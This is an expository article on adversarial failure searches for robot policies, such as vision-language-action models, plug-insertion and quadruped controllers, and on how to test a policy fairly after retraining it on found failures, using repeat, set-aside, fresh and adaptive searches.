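# Held-out adversarial search for robot policies retrained on found failures

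## What a failure search shows, and why retraining changes it

A failure search is a systematic hunt for conditions in which a robot's controller fails at its task. Roboticists often call it red-teaming, and engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars call it falsification. The tester changes the scene, lets the robot try, records whether it succeeded, and uses the record to choose the next scene. Developers then commonly train the controller further on the failures and measure it again. The second measurement is harder to interpret than the first because the failures are now training data and the tester aimed the search at the controller as it was before retraining.

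Failure searches address a gap left by ordinary benchmarks. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large models that take camera images and a text instruction and output robot actions. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which presents a method for generating tests, criticizes VLA evaluation for still relying largely on success rates over predefined or randomly sampled scenes.

### The cycle in one example

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, ran a cycle of search, retraining and re-evaluation on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. In a task of this kind, a robot arm might have to pick up a bowl standing next to a plate, while the bowl's position, the lighting and the camera vary between attempts. The policy is the learned controller that turns camera images and the instruction into arm movements. A rollout is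 one attempt, which ends in success or failure. A perturbation is a change to the test conditions, and the perturbation space is everything that the search may change, together with the limits on those changes. Here the space had 25 dimensions, covering where each object stands, where the camera sits and points, where the light comes from, and the colours of the table background and of reflections. If the instruction no longer matched the scene after a perturbation, for example because the bowl was now far from the plate, a repair step shifted the objects just enough to make it match again.

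The search algorithm picks which conditions to try. Zhao and colleagues used CMA-ES, an optimiser that needs only a score for each candidate. It kept a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers and drew eight sets of conditions at a time. The policy attempted each set four times, and the optimiser then shifted its distribution toward the sets that scored highest. A set scored well if the policy failed often, and higher still if the policy's internal activations fell in a region where the search had so far recorded few failures. The search budget, which is the number of rollouts or amount of compute a search may use, was 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 sets of conditions. The retrained policy is the base policy after further training, here on its own occasional successes in the hard conditions.

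### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Write p(π, θ) for the probability that policy π fails in a rollout under conditions θ. It is a probability because the same scene can go differently twice: some policies sample their actions at random, and a tiny difference in how the gripper touches the rim can decide the outcome. Write Θ for the perturbation space. The worst case is then

R(π) = max p(π, θ), taken over all θ in Θ.

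An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, in effect mapped p for a single perturbation, the position of an irrelevant object on the table, with everything else held fixed. Failures clustered in patches. A policy could be reliable with the object in most places and much worse with it in a few, and the average over the table hid this. Position on a table has only two dimensions, so they could test the whole table on a 14-by-14 grid. The same approach is infeasible in 25 dimensions, where even two settings per dimension make 2²⁵ combinations, about 33.6 million, and the bowl search could test only 800.

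Suppose a tester samples θ₁ to θₙ and the worst of them is θ*. Then p(π, θ*) ≤ R(π), because θ* is one of the points over which R takes its maximum. This holds for any search algorithm and any amount of effort. A search that finds no failure therefore shows only that R(π) is at least roughly zero, which was already known. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the same point about any system that testers can run but not analyse from the inside. Confidence grows with more sampling, but proving that no failure exists could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. Formal verification can give such proofs for systems small enough to analyse mathematically, but large neural networks generally are not.

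Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made this argument earlier for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They observed that any attack on a classifier gives a lower bound on its true worst-case loss, and they called the gap between the two "obscurity". A good score under attack can therefore mean either that the model has few weaknesses or that it has weaknesses this particular attack is bad at finding, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

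The size of the gap is usually unknown, because measuring it requires the full map that the search was meant to replace. An and colleagues had the map, so they could measure it. With 980 rollouts, about a tenth of the number used for the map, their own method recovered on average 82% of the weak region across five policies. Random sampling with the same number of rollouts recovered 49%. A third method, which ran five rollouts in every cell and the rest in the ten that looked worst, recovered 60%, apparently because it committed too early to cells that had looked bad only by chance. These results come from a two-dimensional problem with a single kind of perturbation, and there is no reason to expect better recovery in 25 dimensions.

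The measured failure rate also depends on the search budget. In *Eva-VLA* (2025), another search method for VLAs, failure rates climbed steeply over the optimiser's first 40 iterations and then levelled off. A tester who stopped at iteration ten would have reported a lower failure rate. A search can level off because it has reached R or because it is stuck. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes getting stuck as the standard drawback of falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

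The inequality holds for the true p at θ*, but the search gives only a rough estimate of p. If a policy fails 30% of the time everywhere in Θ and the search tries 800 sets of conditions with four rollouts each, about 60 sets would show three failures in four by chance, and a careless report would give the worst case as at least 75%. The bound therefore needs confirmation rollouts, which are new attempts under the reported conditions that the search did not use to choose those conditions.

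### What retraining does to the result

Training on a found failure normally lowers p there. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training on one deformed plug raised a plug-insertion policy's success on that plug from 25% to 87.8%. The result leaves open what such a gain implies for R.

On its own, it implies very little. R falls only if p falls everywhere it was at or near its maximum and doesn't rise to that level anywhere else. The table shows two possible outcomes of the same retraining on the bowl task, using invented values of p.

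| Conditions | Base policy | Retrained, outcome A | Retrained, outcome B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl near the left edge, dim light (found and trained on) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Camera tilted (never tried) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Bowl in the centre, light from the right (worked before) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| R over these three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In outcome A, the maximum was always at a camera angle that the search never reached. In outcome B, retraining fixed the camera problem but broke something that used to work, so the maximum moved. In both cases, a developer who re-runs the policy on the failure it was retrained on sees 0.80 drop to 0.10.

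Outcome B is plausible because retraining changes weights that the policy uses in every scene, and it often makes the policy worse in scenes it wasn't retrained on. When Zhao and colleagues retrained one model on successes from randomly sampled hard conditions, its success rate on the unperturbed tasks fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

The old search's other results, including the conditions it tried and the regions it marked as dangerous or safe, are an unreliable guide to where the retrained policy might fail. After every batch, the optimiser moved toward conditions in which the base policy had just failed. Its 800 samples are therefore concentrated around the base policy's weak points and sparse everywhere else, including any region where only the retrained policy is weak.

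Uesato and colleagues describe the same problem. If a tester computes attacks on an undefended classifier and replays them on the defended version, the defended version can look robust merely because its weaknesses have moved. One model they examined lost almost no accuracy to replayed attacks, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

The evidence partly supports reusing earlier searches. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, used reinforcement learning to train searchers against series of related systems, either agents on a grid or simulated cars approaching a pedestrian. A searcher that kept its old network and relearned only the last layer started out ahead of one trained from scratch, but finished behind it in three of the four experiments. The exception was a car with a blind spot that shrank from version to version but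 always pointed the same way, so neighbouring versions shared failures. A test cannot assume that retraining also just shrinks the old weak spot, as developers hope, because that is what it is meant to check. A design that blended the old searchers with a new one learned from scratch did get good results, and for the car it sometimes cut the training steps by more than a factor of ten. So old results are reasonable as hints, provided that the new search also explores independently of them and takes its feedback from the retrained policy.

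Researchers can still use the old algorithm to test the retrained policy if they run it again from a new random start rather than reuse the failures it found before retraining. This counts as a new search, though not the most demanding one.

R has its own weakness as a measure. If Θ includes a camera turned to face the wall, R is 1 for every policy and no retraining will change it. Something similar happened when Zhao and colleagues sampled conditions uniformly over the whole allowed range. One model failed so consistently that 3,200 rollouts produced no conditions in which it both failed and succeeded. R can also stay at 1 despite real progress, such as when the area of the table where the policy fails shrinks from a third of the surface to the size of a coin. The limits on Θ therefore need as much care as the search, and a report should include how many rollouts it took to find a failure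 as well as how bad the failure was.

### Four tests of a retrained policy

Developers and evaluators describe at least four different procedures as "testing the retrained policy". They differ in where the test conditions come from.

| Test | What the tester runs | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat test | The retrained policy on the same failures that it trained on | Did the training take hold where the developer applied it? |
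| Set-aside test | The retrained policy on failures from an earlier search that the developer kept out of training | Does the repair carry over to other weaknesses of the base policy? |
| Fresh search | A new search against the retrained policy itself | Where does this policy fail now? |
| Adaptive search | A fresh search designed with knowledge of the retraining and aimed at what it may have missed | Can someone who knows how the developer made the repair get around it? |

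All four tests give lower bounds on R for the retrained policy. The repeat test's bound is very loose because the test covers only conditions where the developer has just reduced p. Goel and colleagues' result on the deformed plug comes from a repeat test. Zhao and colleagues ran a set-aside test, keeping back 20% of the hard conditions from each search. This is a better check because it can expose a policy that has memorised its training cases. But the set-aside failures are failures of the base policy, so a retrained policy with just as many weaknesses in different places would also score better on them than the base policy does.

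Only a fresh search chooses conditions based on how the retrained policy behaves. The case for going further, to an adaptive search, comes from computer security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tell anyone who proposes a defence to ask "what attack could possibly defeat this defense?" and then to try every attack that might. They argue that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

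The bowl example shows why such knowledge is useful. Zhao and colleagues' retraining data contained only conditions in which the base policy had succeeded at least once in four attempts, because the method trains by imitating successes. A tester who knows this can start the new search with the conditions in which the policy failed all four attempts, after checking that the task is still physically possible. A search without that knowledge might reach the same conditions eventually, or run out of budget first.

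### Three failure rates that are easy to confuse

A sentence such as "the retrained policy fails 12% of the time" can refer to three different quantities.

One measure is the failure rate in ordinary use, which is the average of p(π, θ) when θ follows the distribution of conditions the robot will meet in service. Estimating it requires a random sample from those conditions, or a model of how often each occurs. This rate matters for most commercial purposes, but it barely reflects rare disasters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion runs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure.

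Another measure is the failure rate on a chosen set of hard cases, which is the average of p over that set. It depends heavily on which cases are chosen. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the same base policy failed in 1.6% of rollouts on the standard tasks, 22.6% on hard conditions found by random sampling, 45.0% on those found by plain CMA-ES, and 62.0% on those found by their own diversity-seeking search. A hard-set rate is useful for comparing two policies on the same set, but not for estimating how often the robot will fail in a kitchen. Even the comparison is biased against a policy if the set was built from that policy's failures.

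Failures found by a search can help estimate the failure rate in ordinary service, but only after reweighting. Importance sampling, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, weights each failure by the probability of its conditions in service divided by the probability that the search would draw them. Without this correction, a search that concentrates on conditions likely to cause failure will make the estimated rate too high.

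The remaining quantity is the worst case found within a budget, which is the highest confirmed p among the conditions the search tried. It bounds R from below. It means little without the budget, the algorithm and the perturbation space, and the scoring rule can matter too. Zhao and colleagues gave a score of zero to conditions in which all four rollouts failed, to keep the search on tasks the policy could sometimes do. That is sensible for collecting training data, but it also means the highest failure rate their search could record was three in four, however bad the true worst case was.

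## Testing on the failures already found

The repeat test and the set-aside test both reuse failures that the developer already has, so they are an easy way to gather evidence that retraining worked. But a policy can make large gains on both without becoming more robust overall.

### The repeat test

Goel and colleagues used repeat tests for the plug-insertion policies they retrained. Their search changes the shape of the object, which is represented as a mesh of triangles. It moves some of the triangles' corner points, called handles, and holds others, called anchors, still. A solver then computes a smooth surface consistent with both, so pulling a few handles outward makes a bulge in the plug's body instead of a row of spikes. A person can pick the handles, or a vision-language model can propose them from rendered views of the object. Dense anchors on the connector head keep the part that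 enters the socket close to its original shape.

The search keeps ten deformed shapes at a time. In each of ten iterations, it adds small random displacements to half of the handles, runs the policy on every shape in simulation, and copies the shapes with the lowest success rates into the next iteration. At the end, it returns the shape with the lowest success rate from any iteration. The simulator runs 128 insertion attempts in parallel from varied starting positions, so each success rate is based on many more rollouts than the four per scene in the bowl experiments.

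Goel and colleagues retrained a separate copy of the policy for each of two of these shapes. Each copy was trained on its shape and the original plug with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps toward actions that earned more reward. The researchers also 3D-printed both shapes and made 40 attempts per shape with a real arm, without further training on hardware. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a dash where the paper has no result.

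| Test | Base policy | Retrained on shape 1 | Retrained on shape 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape 1, simulation | 25.0 | 87.8 | – |
| Shape 2, simulation | 45.0 | – | 93.8 |
| Original plug, simulation | 96.0 | 87.5 | 96.0 |
| Shape 1, hardware | 22.5 | 90.0 | – |
| Shape 2, hardware | 55.0 | – | 82.5 |
| Original plug, hardware | 90.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |

Another policy, which also receives a 3D point cloud of the plug, was trained on five deformed shapes together, and its success rate on them rose from 31.3% to 81.3%. Retraining therefore improved performance on the shapes used for training, and for the two printed shapes the improvement carried over to hardware, where friction and contact differ from the simulator's.

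Results on the original plug are more mixed. The paper describes performance on it as preserved, which is right for two of the three retrained policies, but the success rate of the one retrained on shape 1 fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation. If both figures come from 128 attempts, failures rose from about 5 to 16, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only one or two of a hundred comparisons. On hardware, the matching drop was two extra failures in 40 attempts, too few to interpret. The policy may have got worse because none of its inputs describes the plug's shape. The paper lists 24 input numbers, which cover the arm's joints, the gripper's pose and the target's pose. Retraining may therefore have had to find one way of moving for both plugs, which worked less well on the original.

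Every object in these tests was also in the training data, including the original plug. The easiest way to add evidence would have been to fill in the table's dashes by running each copy on the other copy's shape. This would have taken another 128 simulated attempts per copy and provided a small held-out test. Goel and colleagues also don't report a new shape search against any retrained policy. They conclude that their method can improve robustness "without overfitting", but a policy that had only memorized its training plugs could have produced the same table.

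A repeat test is still worth running first, because it can reveal problems that need diagnosing before a new search. If the retrained policy keeps failing in conditions it was retrained on, training may have stopped too early, the demonstrations may have been poor, the policy's sensors may be unable to register the change, or the task may be physically impossible there. A new search makes little sense until the developer knows which. A good result is evidence only that the retraining fixed the failures already found. Those failures are also useful as a regression suite for later versions of the policy, since an unrelated update can bring an old fault back.

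### Improvement without any retraining

Even that claim needs the right baseline. Suppose a perturbation space contains 1,000 scenes and the policy fails 20% of the time in every one of them. A tester runs four rollouts per scene and lists each scene with at least three failures. For any one scene, the chance of getting onto the list is

4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.0272,

so about 27 scenes make it. Their average recorded failure rate is about 76%, since each of them failed three or four times out of four. If the tester now runs the same policy on those 27 scenes again, it will fail about 20% of the time, as it does everywhere else. Success appears to have risen from 24% to 80%, and nobody has retrained anything.

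This is a selection effect, also called regression to the mean. The search chose the scenes partly because the policy had bad luck in them, and that bad luck doesn't repeat.

Real policies do fail often in some scenes, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. If 50 of the 1,000 scenes in the example instead fail 80% of the time, the list has about 67 scenes, made up of 41 of those 50 and 26 others that got there by chance. The recorded failure rate over the list is 83%, while the true rate is 57%. A developer who compared the search's records with a test after retraining would credit the retraining with those 26 percentage points as well as any real improvement.

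The remedy is to run the base policy again on the final list of scenes, run the retrained policy on the same list with the same number of new rollouts, and compare only those rollouts. The tester uses the counts from the search only to choose the scenes. A tester who then keeps only the scenes that again fail three times has made a second selection, and needs another batch of rollouts to get an unbiased failure rate for the scenes that remain.

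More rollouts per scene during the search also help. If the tester in the first example had run 20 rollouts per scene and required 15 failures, fewer than one scene in a million would have met that threshold by chance. Similarly, the deformed plugs were tested enough times that bad luck can't plausibly explain their failures. A shape with a true success rate of 96% would almost never succeed in only 25% of 128 attempts. The printed plugs also caused frequent failures on hardware.

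### A set-aside test in full

Zhao and colleagues re-ran the base policy on their reserved scenes, with four rollouts in each, so this selection effect does not affect the gains they report. They also tested every policy on every set of scenes, which gives much more information than a single before-and-after figure.

The experiments used three VLAs (π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5) and three ways of finding hard scenes. The first sampled scenes at random near the default layout. The second used CMA-ES to look only for failures. The third was Q-DEG, the diversity-seeking search from the bowl example. Q-DEG compresses the policy's internal activations at the start of a rollout to two numbers, divides that plane into a 100-by-100 grid, and tries to find a scene with a high failure rate for as many squares as it can.

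Zhao and colleagues reserved 20% of each method's scenes for testing. For each method, they retrained a separate copy of the VLA on successful rollouts from the other 80%, mixed with a tenth of the original training data to limit forgetting. This gave four policies per VLA, including the base policy. They ran all four on the ten default tasks, 50 times each, and on the reserved scenes from all three methods. The table gives success rates in per cent.

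| VLA | Test scenes | Base policy | Retrained on random scenes | Retrained on CMA-ES scenes | Retrained on Q-DEG scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0-FAST | Default | 96.80 | 68.60 | 82.60 | 89.60 |
| π0-FAST | Random | 29.15 | 39.40 | 37.79 | 48.73 |
| π0-FAST | CMA-ES | 27.90 | 38.46 | 24.81 | 29.82 |
| π0-FAST | Q-DEG | 54.83 | 51.28 | 36.89 | 56.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Default | 96.20 | 94.80 | 86.70 | 93.80 |
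| OpenVLA-OFT | Random | 56.25 | 82.29 | 68.75 | 78.13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | CMA-ES | 45.75 | 52.52 | 48.27 | 75.79 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Q-DEG | 47.19 | 50.77 | 55.61 | 69.13 |
| π0.5 | Default | 98.40 | 85.60 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| π0.5 | Random | 77.38 | 77.98 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
| π0.5 | CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
| π0.5 | Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 70.45 | 81.81 |

Retraining π0.5 on Q-DEG scenes raised its success rate on Q-DEG's own reserved scenes from 38.03% to 81.81%, a gain of almost 44 points and the largest in the table. On scenes found by CMA-ES, the same retraining raised its success rate only from 54.98% to 58.00%. The policy had never trained on the scenes in either test, yet a developer who ran only one of them could report a large gain or almost none, depending on which test they chose.

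Retraining without a search produced about three-quarters of the 44-point gain. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5 on scenes sampled uniformly from the whole allowed range. That copy scored 71.67% on Q-DEG's reserved scenes. On the CMA-ES scenes it scored 60.19%, slightly better than the copy retrained on Q-DEG scenes. So the Q-DEG test set for π0.5 seems to consist of failures that many kinds of further training can fix. The remaining ten points are the fair measure of what Q-DEG's search added.

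OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, did improve on failures that another algorithm had found. Retraining it on Q-DEG scenes raised its success on CMA-ES scenes from 45.75% to 75.79%, a larger gain than on Q-DEG's own scenes. It's unclear why one VLA generalised and another didn't. The table gives one number per combination, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the difference could be due to the models or to chance in a single run.

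For π0-FAST, retraining on Q-DEG scenes raised success on Q-DEG's reserved scenes from 54.83% to 56.13%, and retraining on CMA-ES scenes slightly lowered success on CMA-ES's reserved scenes. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the retrained policies did on the 80% of scenes they trained on, so we can't tell whether π0-FAST failed to learn to handle those scenes, or learned to but couldn't handle new ones. The first problem calls for better training, and the second for more varied failures to train on.

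According to the paper, Q-DEG consistently improves the base policy on adversarial scenes. The success rate rises in all nine comparisons, but three of the gains are about three points or less. At four rollouts per scene, a test set of 80 scenes would give 320 rollouts, and the difference between two success rates measured on that many rollouts typically varies by around four points by chance alone. I would therefore count those three gains as no clear change. Proper confidence intervals would also have to account for the similarity between rollouts in the same scene.

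### Whose failures are in the test set?

The reserved scenes all came from searches against the base policy, so testing on them favours a retrained policy whose weaknesses have merely moved. This advantage can be large even when two policies are equally robust. Suppose each policy fails 90% of the time in one tenth of the perturbation space and 5% of the time in the rest, and their weak tenths are unrelated. If a search finds the first policy's weak tenth and the test scenes are drawn from it, the first policy succeeds 10% of the time and the second 86.5%. Searching against the second policy instead would reverse the scores.

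Something like this may have happened with π0.5. The copy retrained on random scenes gained 24 points on Q-DEG's reserved scenes, but it dropped from 98.40% to 85.60% on the default tasks and lost more than five points on the CMA-ES scenes. A tester who had only the Q-DEG scenes would have seen a clear improvement and missed both losses.

The hardware trials suggest how retraining can replace one error with another. Zhao and colleagues had a real arm reach for a bowl next to a plate, 20 times with each policy. The base version of π0.5 frequently went to an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl. After retraining on CMA-ES scenes, the policy often ended up to the lower right instead. If a developer had recorded only scenes in which the arm drifts to the upper right, the retrained policy could appear fixed on them and still miss the bowl, so the developer would need a new search to find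 the new error.

The reserved scenes also exclude any scene where the base policy failed all four rollouts. Zhao and colleagues needed that rule to collect successes for training, but it isn't necessary for testing.

The rule removes most of the worst scenes from the test. If the base policy fails in a scene 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all four rollouts, which excludes the scene. At a 50% failure rate, the chance is 6%. The test set is therefore weighted toward scenes that the base policy sometimes completes, which are plausibly the easiest to repair by imitating its own successes. If so, the reported gains are larger than they would be across all the hard scenes. The rule also hides cases where the policy consistently failed before retraining and still does in the same conditions.

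A tester can avoid this by keeping the always-failed scenes for evaluation. The tester needs to check that the task is possible in each scene, for instance by having a person steer the robot through it or by running a motion planner that is given the position of every object. Scenes that pass the check belong in the test set, preferably with their results reported separately. The retrained policy may well score zero on them, which is worth knowing before deployment.

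### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

The quality of a set-aside test depends on how different the failures kept back are from those used for training. Search algorithms make the two sets hard to separate because they produce groups of similar scenes. Zhao and colleagues report that CMA-ES scenes tended to cluster around a few configurations. Q-DEG scenes are more spread out, but when the search gets stuck it restarts from a scene it has already found, so many of its scenes are also small variations on earlier ones.

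Suppose the search has found a bowl position with dim light that defeats the policy, and has recorded it five times with the bowl shifted by a few millimetres. The developer now sends each scene at random to training with probability 80% or to testing with probability 20%. For a family of m near-identical scenes, the chance that a given test scene has at least one near-copy in training is

1 − 0.2^(m−1).

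This is 80% with two scenes in the family, 96% with three, and 99.8% with five. The test has then become a repeat test again, though each scene in it is technically new.

Zhao and colleagues don't say how they chose their 20%, so leakage is possible, but the evidence for it in their table is mixed. Leakage should make a policy do especially well on reserved scenes from the search used to retrain it. The Q-DEG copy of π0.5 shows that pattern, gaining 44 points on Q-DEG's reserved scenes but only 3 and 11 on the others. The CMA-ES copies don't, even though CMA-ES scenes cluster the most. Retraining π0.5 on CMA-ES scenes raised its score by 14 points on CMA-ES's reserved scenes and 32 on Q-DEG's. So near-duplicates alone can't explain the table. The Q-DEG pattern for π0.5 could also arise if Q-DEG scenes share causes of failure that CMA-ES scenes lack.

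The safer method is to decide what counts as one failure and keep each failure entirely in either the retraining set or the test set. Several definitions are reasonable, and the right one depends on what the developer wants to claim.

For shape perturbations, the natural unit to split by is the object, so all deformed versions of one mug go to either training or testing. If the claim is about new kinds of object, the unit has to be larger, because a policy trained on five mugs has already seen most of the features of a sixth.

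Splitting by search run is the simplest to organise. The developer runs the search several times against the base policy with different random seeds and starting points, trains on the failures from some runs and tests on the rest. This breaks the chain by which one scene gives rise to the next. It doesn't guarantee that the runs found different things, because several runs can converge on the same glaring weakness. In the table above, the results on scenes from another method's search are already split in this way, which makes them the better evidence about carry-over. (Crossing several algorithms on purpose is a larger design, with its own problems.)

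Splitting by failure cluster deals with runs that converge. For scenes described by numbers, it can go like this:

1. Rescale each parameter by its allowed range, so that a centimetre of bowl position and a degree of camera tilt become comparable.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of found failures.
3. Link every pair closer than a chosen threshold, and treat all scenes connected by a chain of links as one cluster.
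4. Assign whole clusters to training or testing.

The threshold should reflect the width of a typical failure region. A tester can estimate this width by starting from a few confirmed failures, gradually moving the conditions away from them, and noting where the base policy's failure rate drops to that of the surrounding conditions. The developer should fix the threshold before seeing any results from the retrained policy, because a threshold chosen afterward could make almost any set-aside test look good.

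Distance in the parameters will miss some related failures. A dim scene with the bowl on the left and a dim scene with the bowl on the right are far apart in the parameters, but the policy may fail in both because it can't find the rim in poor light. Watching the rollouts can reveal these links, since failures with the same cause often look alike, as with the arm that kept drifting to the same side of the bowl. Plotting the retrained policy's success against each test scene's distance from the nearest training scene is also useful. If success falls steadily with distance, that suggests the retraining fixed only failures close to the training scenes.

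All of these splits leave fewer independent test cases than there are scenes. Sixty scenes in eight clusters are closer to eight independent cases than to sixty, so the confidence interval should be wider than it would be for sixty independent scenes.

### Held-out objects

Goel, first author of the plug experiments, separates training objects from test objects in a later thesis, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* (2026). The shape search takes hours for each object, which is too slow to supply deformed shapes for large-scale training. The thesis therefore introduces CrashGen, a generative model that takes a point cloud of an object and proposes handle movements likely to cause failures. CrashGen learned from the handle movements that the search had found, and it takes seconds per object. Simulation confirmed that it produced failure-inducing variants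 for over 80% of the objects held out from its training.

Goel then retrained Contact-GraspNet, a model that predicts where a gripper should grasp an object, on a mix of original objects and CrashGen variants. Grasp success on held-out objects improved by up to 21% in simulation and 30% on a real robot. These are best-case figures, so the average gain may be considerably smaller.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier plug results for two reasons. First, no version of the held-out objects was in the training data, so a model can't do well on them by memorising particular deformed shapes. Second, the comparison is with a model that Goel also retrained, but only on the original objects. This separates the benefit of the failure-inducing shapes from the benefit of extra training, which comparing a base policy with a retrained one can't do.

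Success on new objects is still different from success on new failures, since a held-out screwdriver may be an easy object that the base model already grasped well. A combined test would first hold out the objects, then search for deformations of them that the base model fails to grasp, and run both models on those deformations. It would show whether the repair carries over to hard versions of objects that are new to the model, but it would still only cover failures of the base model.

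### Two further designs

Published accounts don't always make it easy to see which test a retrained policy has passed. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMD*, trained a separate reinforcement learning agent to predict which changes to a scene will make a manipulation policy fail. They then retrained a cube-lifting policy on the failures that the agent ranked highest, and its accuracy rose from 67.91% to 92.83%. Retraining on all known failures reached only 85.48% and took 9.0 gigabytes of data instead of 1.3. (The paper's table labels that comparison "all failures", while its text calls them randomly selected, so it's uncertain what the second policy trained on.)

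In the paper's section on unseen environments, Sagar and colleagues tested the agent that predicts failures, not the retrained policy. They asked the agent to judge 21 variations missing from its own training, and its accuracy was between 61% and 80% across four simulated tasks. The main text doesn't describe any variations kept out of the lifting policy's retraining, so the 92.83% is best read as a repeat test, at least in part.

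In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (2026), Srikanth, Liang and colleagues searched over the wording of instructions. A VLA might succeed at "push Coke can" but fail when someone asks it to nudge the soda can gently. Their method, Q-DIG, has a vision-language model rewrite each instruction in eight styles, such as slang or needless step-by-step detail. For each style, it keeps the instruction with the highest value of s(1 − s), where s is the VLA's success rate. This score peaks when the VLA succeeds half the time and is zero when it always fails, so Q-DIG, like Q-DEG, avoids the worst cases. The purpose here is to exclude wordings so strange that no user would say them.

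| | RoboMD | Q-DIG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the search changes | The scene, such as lighting, colours and objects | The wording of the instruction |
| What the policy retrained on | The failures that the agent ranked highest | Existing demonstrations, paired with eight new instructions per task as well as the original |
| What the retrained policy then faced | Scene variations, with no separate test set in the main text | Instructions that it had not trained on |
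| Result | 67.91% to 92.83% on a lifting task | Higher success on unseen instructions |
| Closest type of test | Repeat test | Set-aside test |

Unseen instructions are a better test than repeated ones, but near-duplicates are a problem for language too. Q-DIG creates new instructions by rewriting ones it has already found, so a policy trained on "gently push the can" might be tested on "carefully push the can", which hardly differs from it. A developer can apply the clustering procedure to sentences by using an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. Q-DIG already uses such a model to keep its proposals varied.

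Q-DIG's retraining method creates a further weakness in instruction tests. It splits 50 demonstrations per task among nine instructions, so the policy is trained on many wordings paired with the same kind of movement. The policy could learn to rely less on the words, which would make it look very robust to rephrasing. Whether a test detects this depends on its tasks. Srikanth and colleagues found that VLAs could solve the LIBERO-Spatial tasks from the camera images alone, because each starting scene went with only one task. They used LIBERO-Goal instead, where ten tasks share a starting setup and only the instruction identifies which one the robot should do.

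## What a new search finds in a retrained policy

Researchers have repeated the search on retrained walking robots and, in much more depth, on retrained programs that play the board game Go. The retrained systems usually withstood the old attacks but failed under new ones. The one clear exception is a strong walking controller that a second search couldn't make fall.

### Attacking a walking controller twice

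In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances that make a four-legged robot fall. They used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network as the attacker. At every control step, it receives the same sensor readings as the walking controller and outputs the next push. It loses reward for every moment the robot stays up. It also gains a little reward for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints, which gives it a training signal before it first causes a fall.

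Shi and colleagues ran their first experiment in simulation, using a deliberately simple controller that had no view of the terrain and walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The attacker could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, but sideways it could push only toward positive y. It learned to make the robot fall, and the researchers fine-tuned the controller on these attacks. They then trained against the retrained controller a new attacker that could also push toward negative y. This attacker made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing toward negative y.

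The retrained controller had therefore not learned to handle the mirror image of the pushes it practised on. But the experiment doesn't test robustness within the original limits, because the limits changed between the two searches. That test would need a second attacker with the first one's restrictions. If that attacker failed, the repair would have held within the original perturbation space, and the weakness to negative pushes would come from leaving them out of that space. If the attacker succeeded, the repair would have been incomplete even against the kind of push it was meant for. The new attacker tended to push in negative y, which weakly suggests that positive pushes had become harder to exploit.

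Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. The controller had practised only with pushes within 45 degrees of the forward-backward line, so a sideways push from either side could knock it over. The first attacker exploited one side. After fine-tuning, the controller resisted pushes from that side, but a second attacker could still knock it over from the other. Shi and colleagues mention no change in the attacker's limits, so the first attacker could apparently have exploited either side. They observe that each training run of their attacker tends to converge on a single strategy. Retraining on the second attack then made the controller much harder to push over from either side. The researchers created both weaknesses on purpose, so the experiment shows that a first search can miss one of them, but not how often that happens.

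Four standard kinds of random push caused no falls in 1,000 trials against the original simple controller, while the trained attacker succeeded every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each with a joystick, and three of them made the robot fall. A developer who retrained this controller and then checked it with random pushes would probably have recorded no falls, as before the retraining, and missed the failures that the new search found.

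### A controller that withstood the second search

The stronger controller in the study had been used in a winning entry to DARPA's underground robotics competition, and it rarely fails in the field. The attacker could combine false velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. Any two of these together could make the robot fall, but none could alone. An attack with only false commands and orientation errors also worked on the real robot, but it stopped working when the researchers scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees.

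Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned this controller in simulation, replacing random disturbances with a 5% chance of meeting the attacker, and trained new attackers against the result. The new attackers failed. They also failed after the researchers raised the limit on orientation errors to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot while an operator pushed it. The retrained controller followed commands about as accurately as before.

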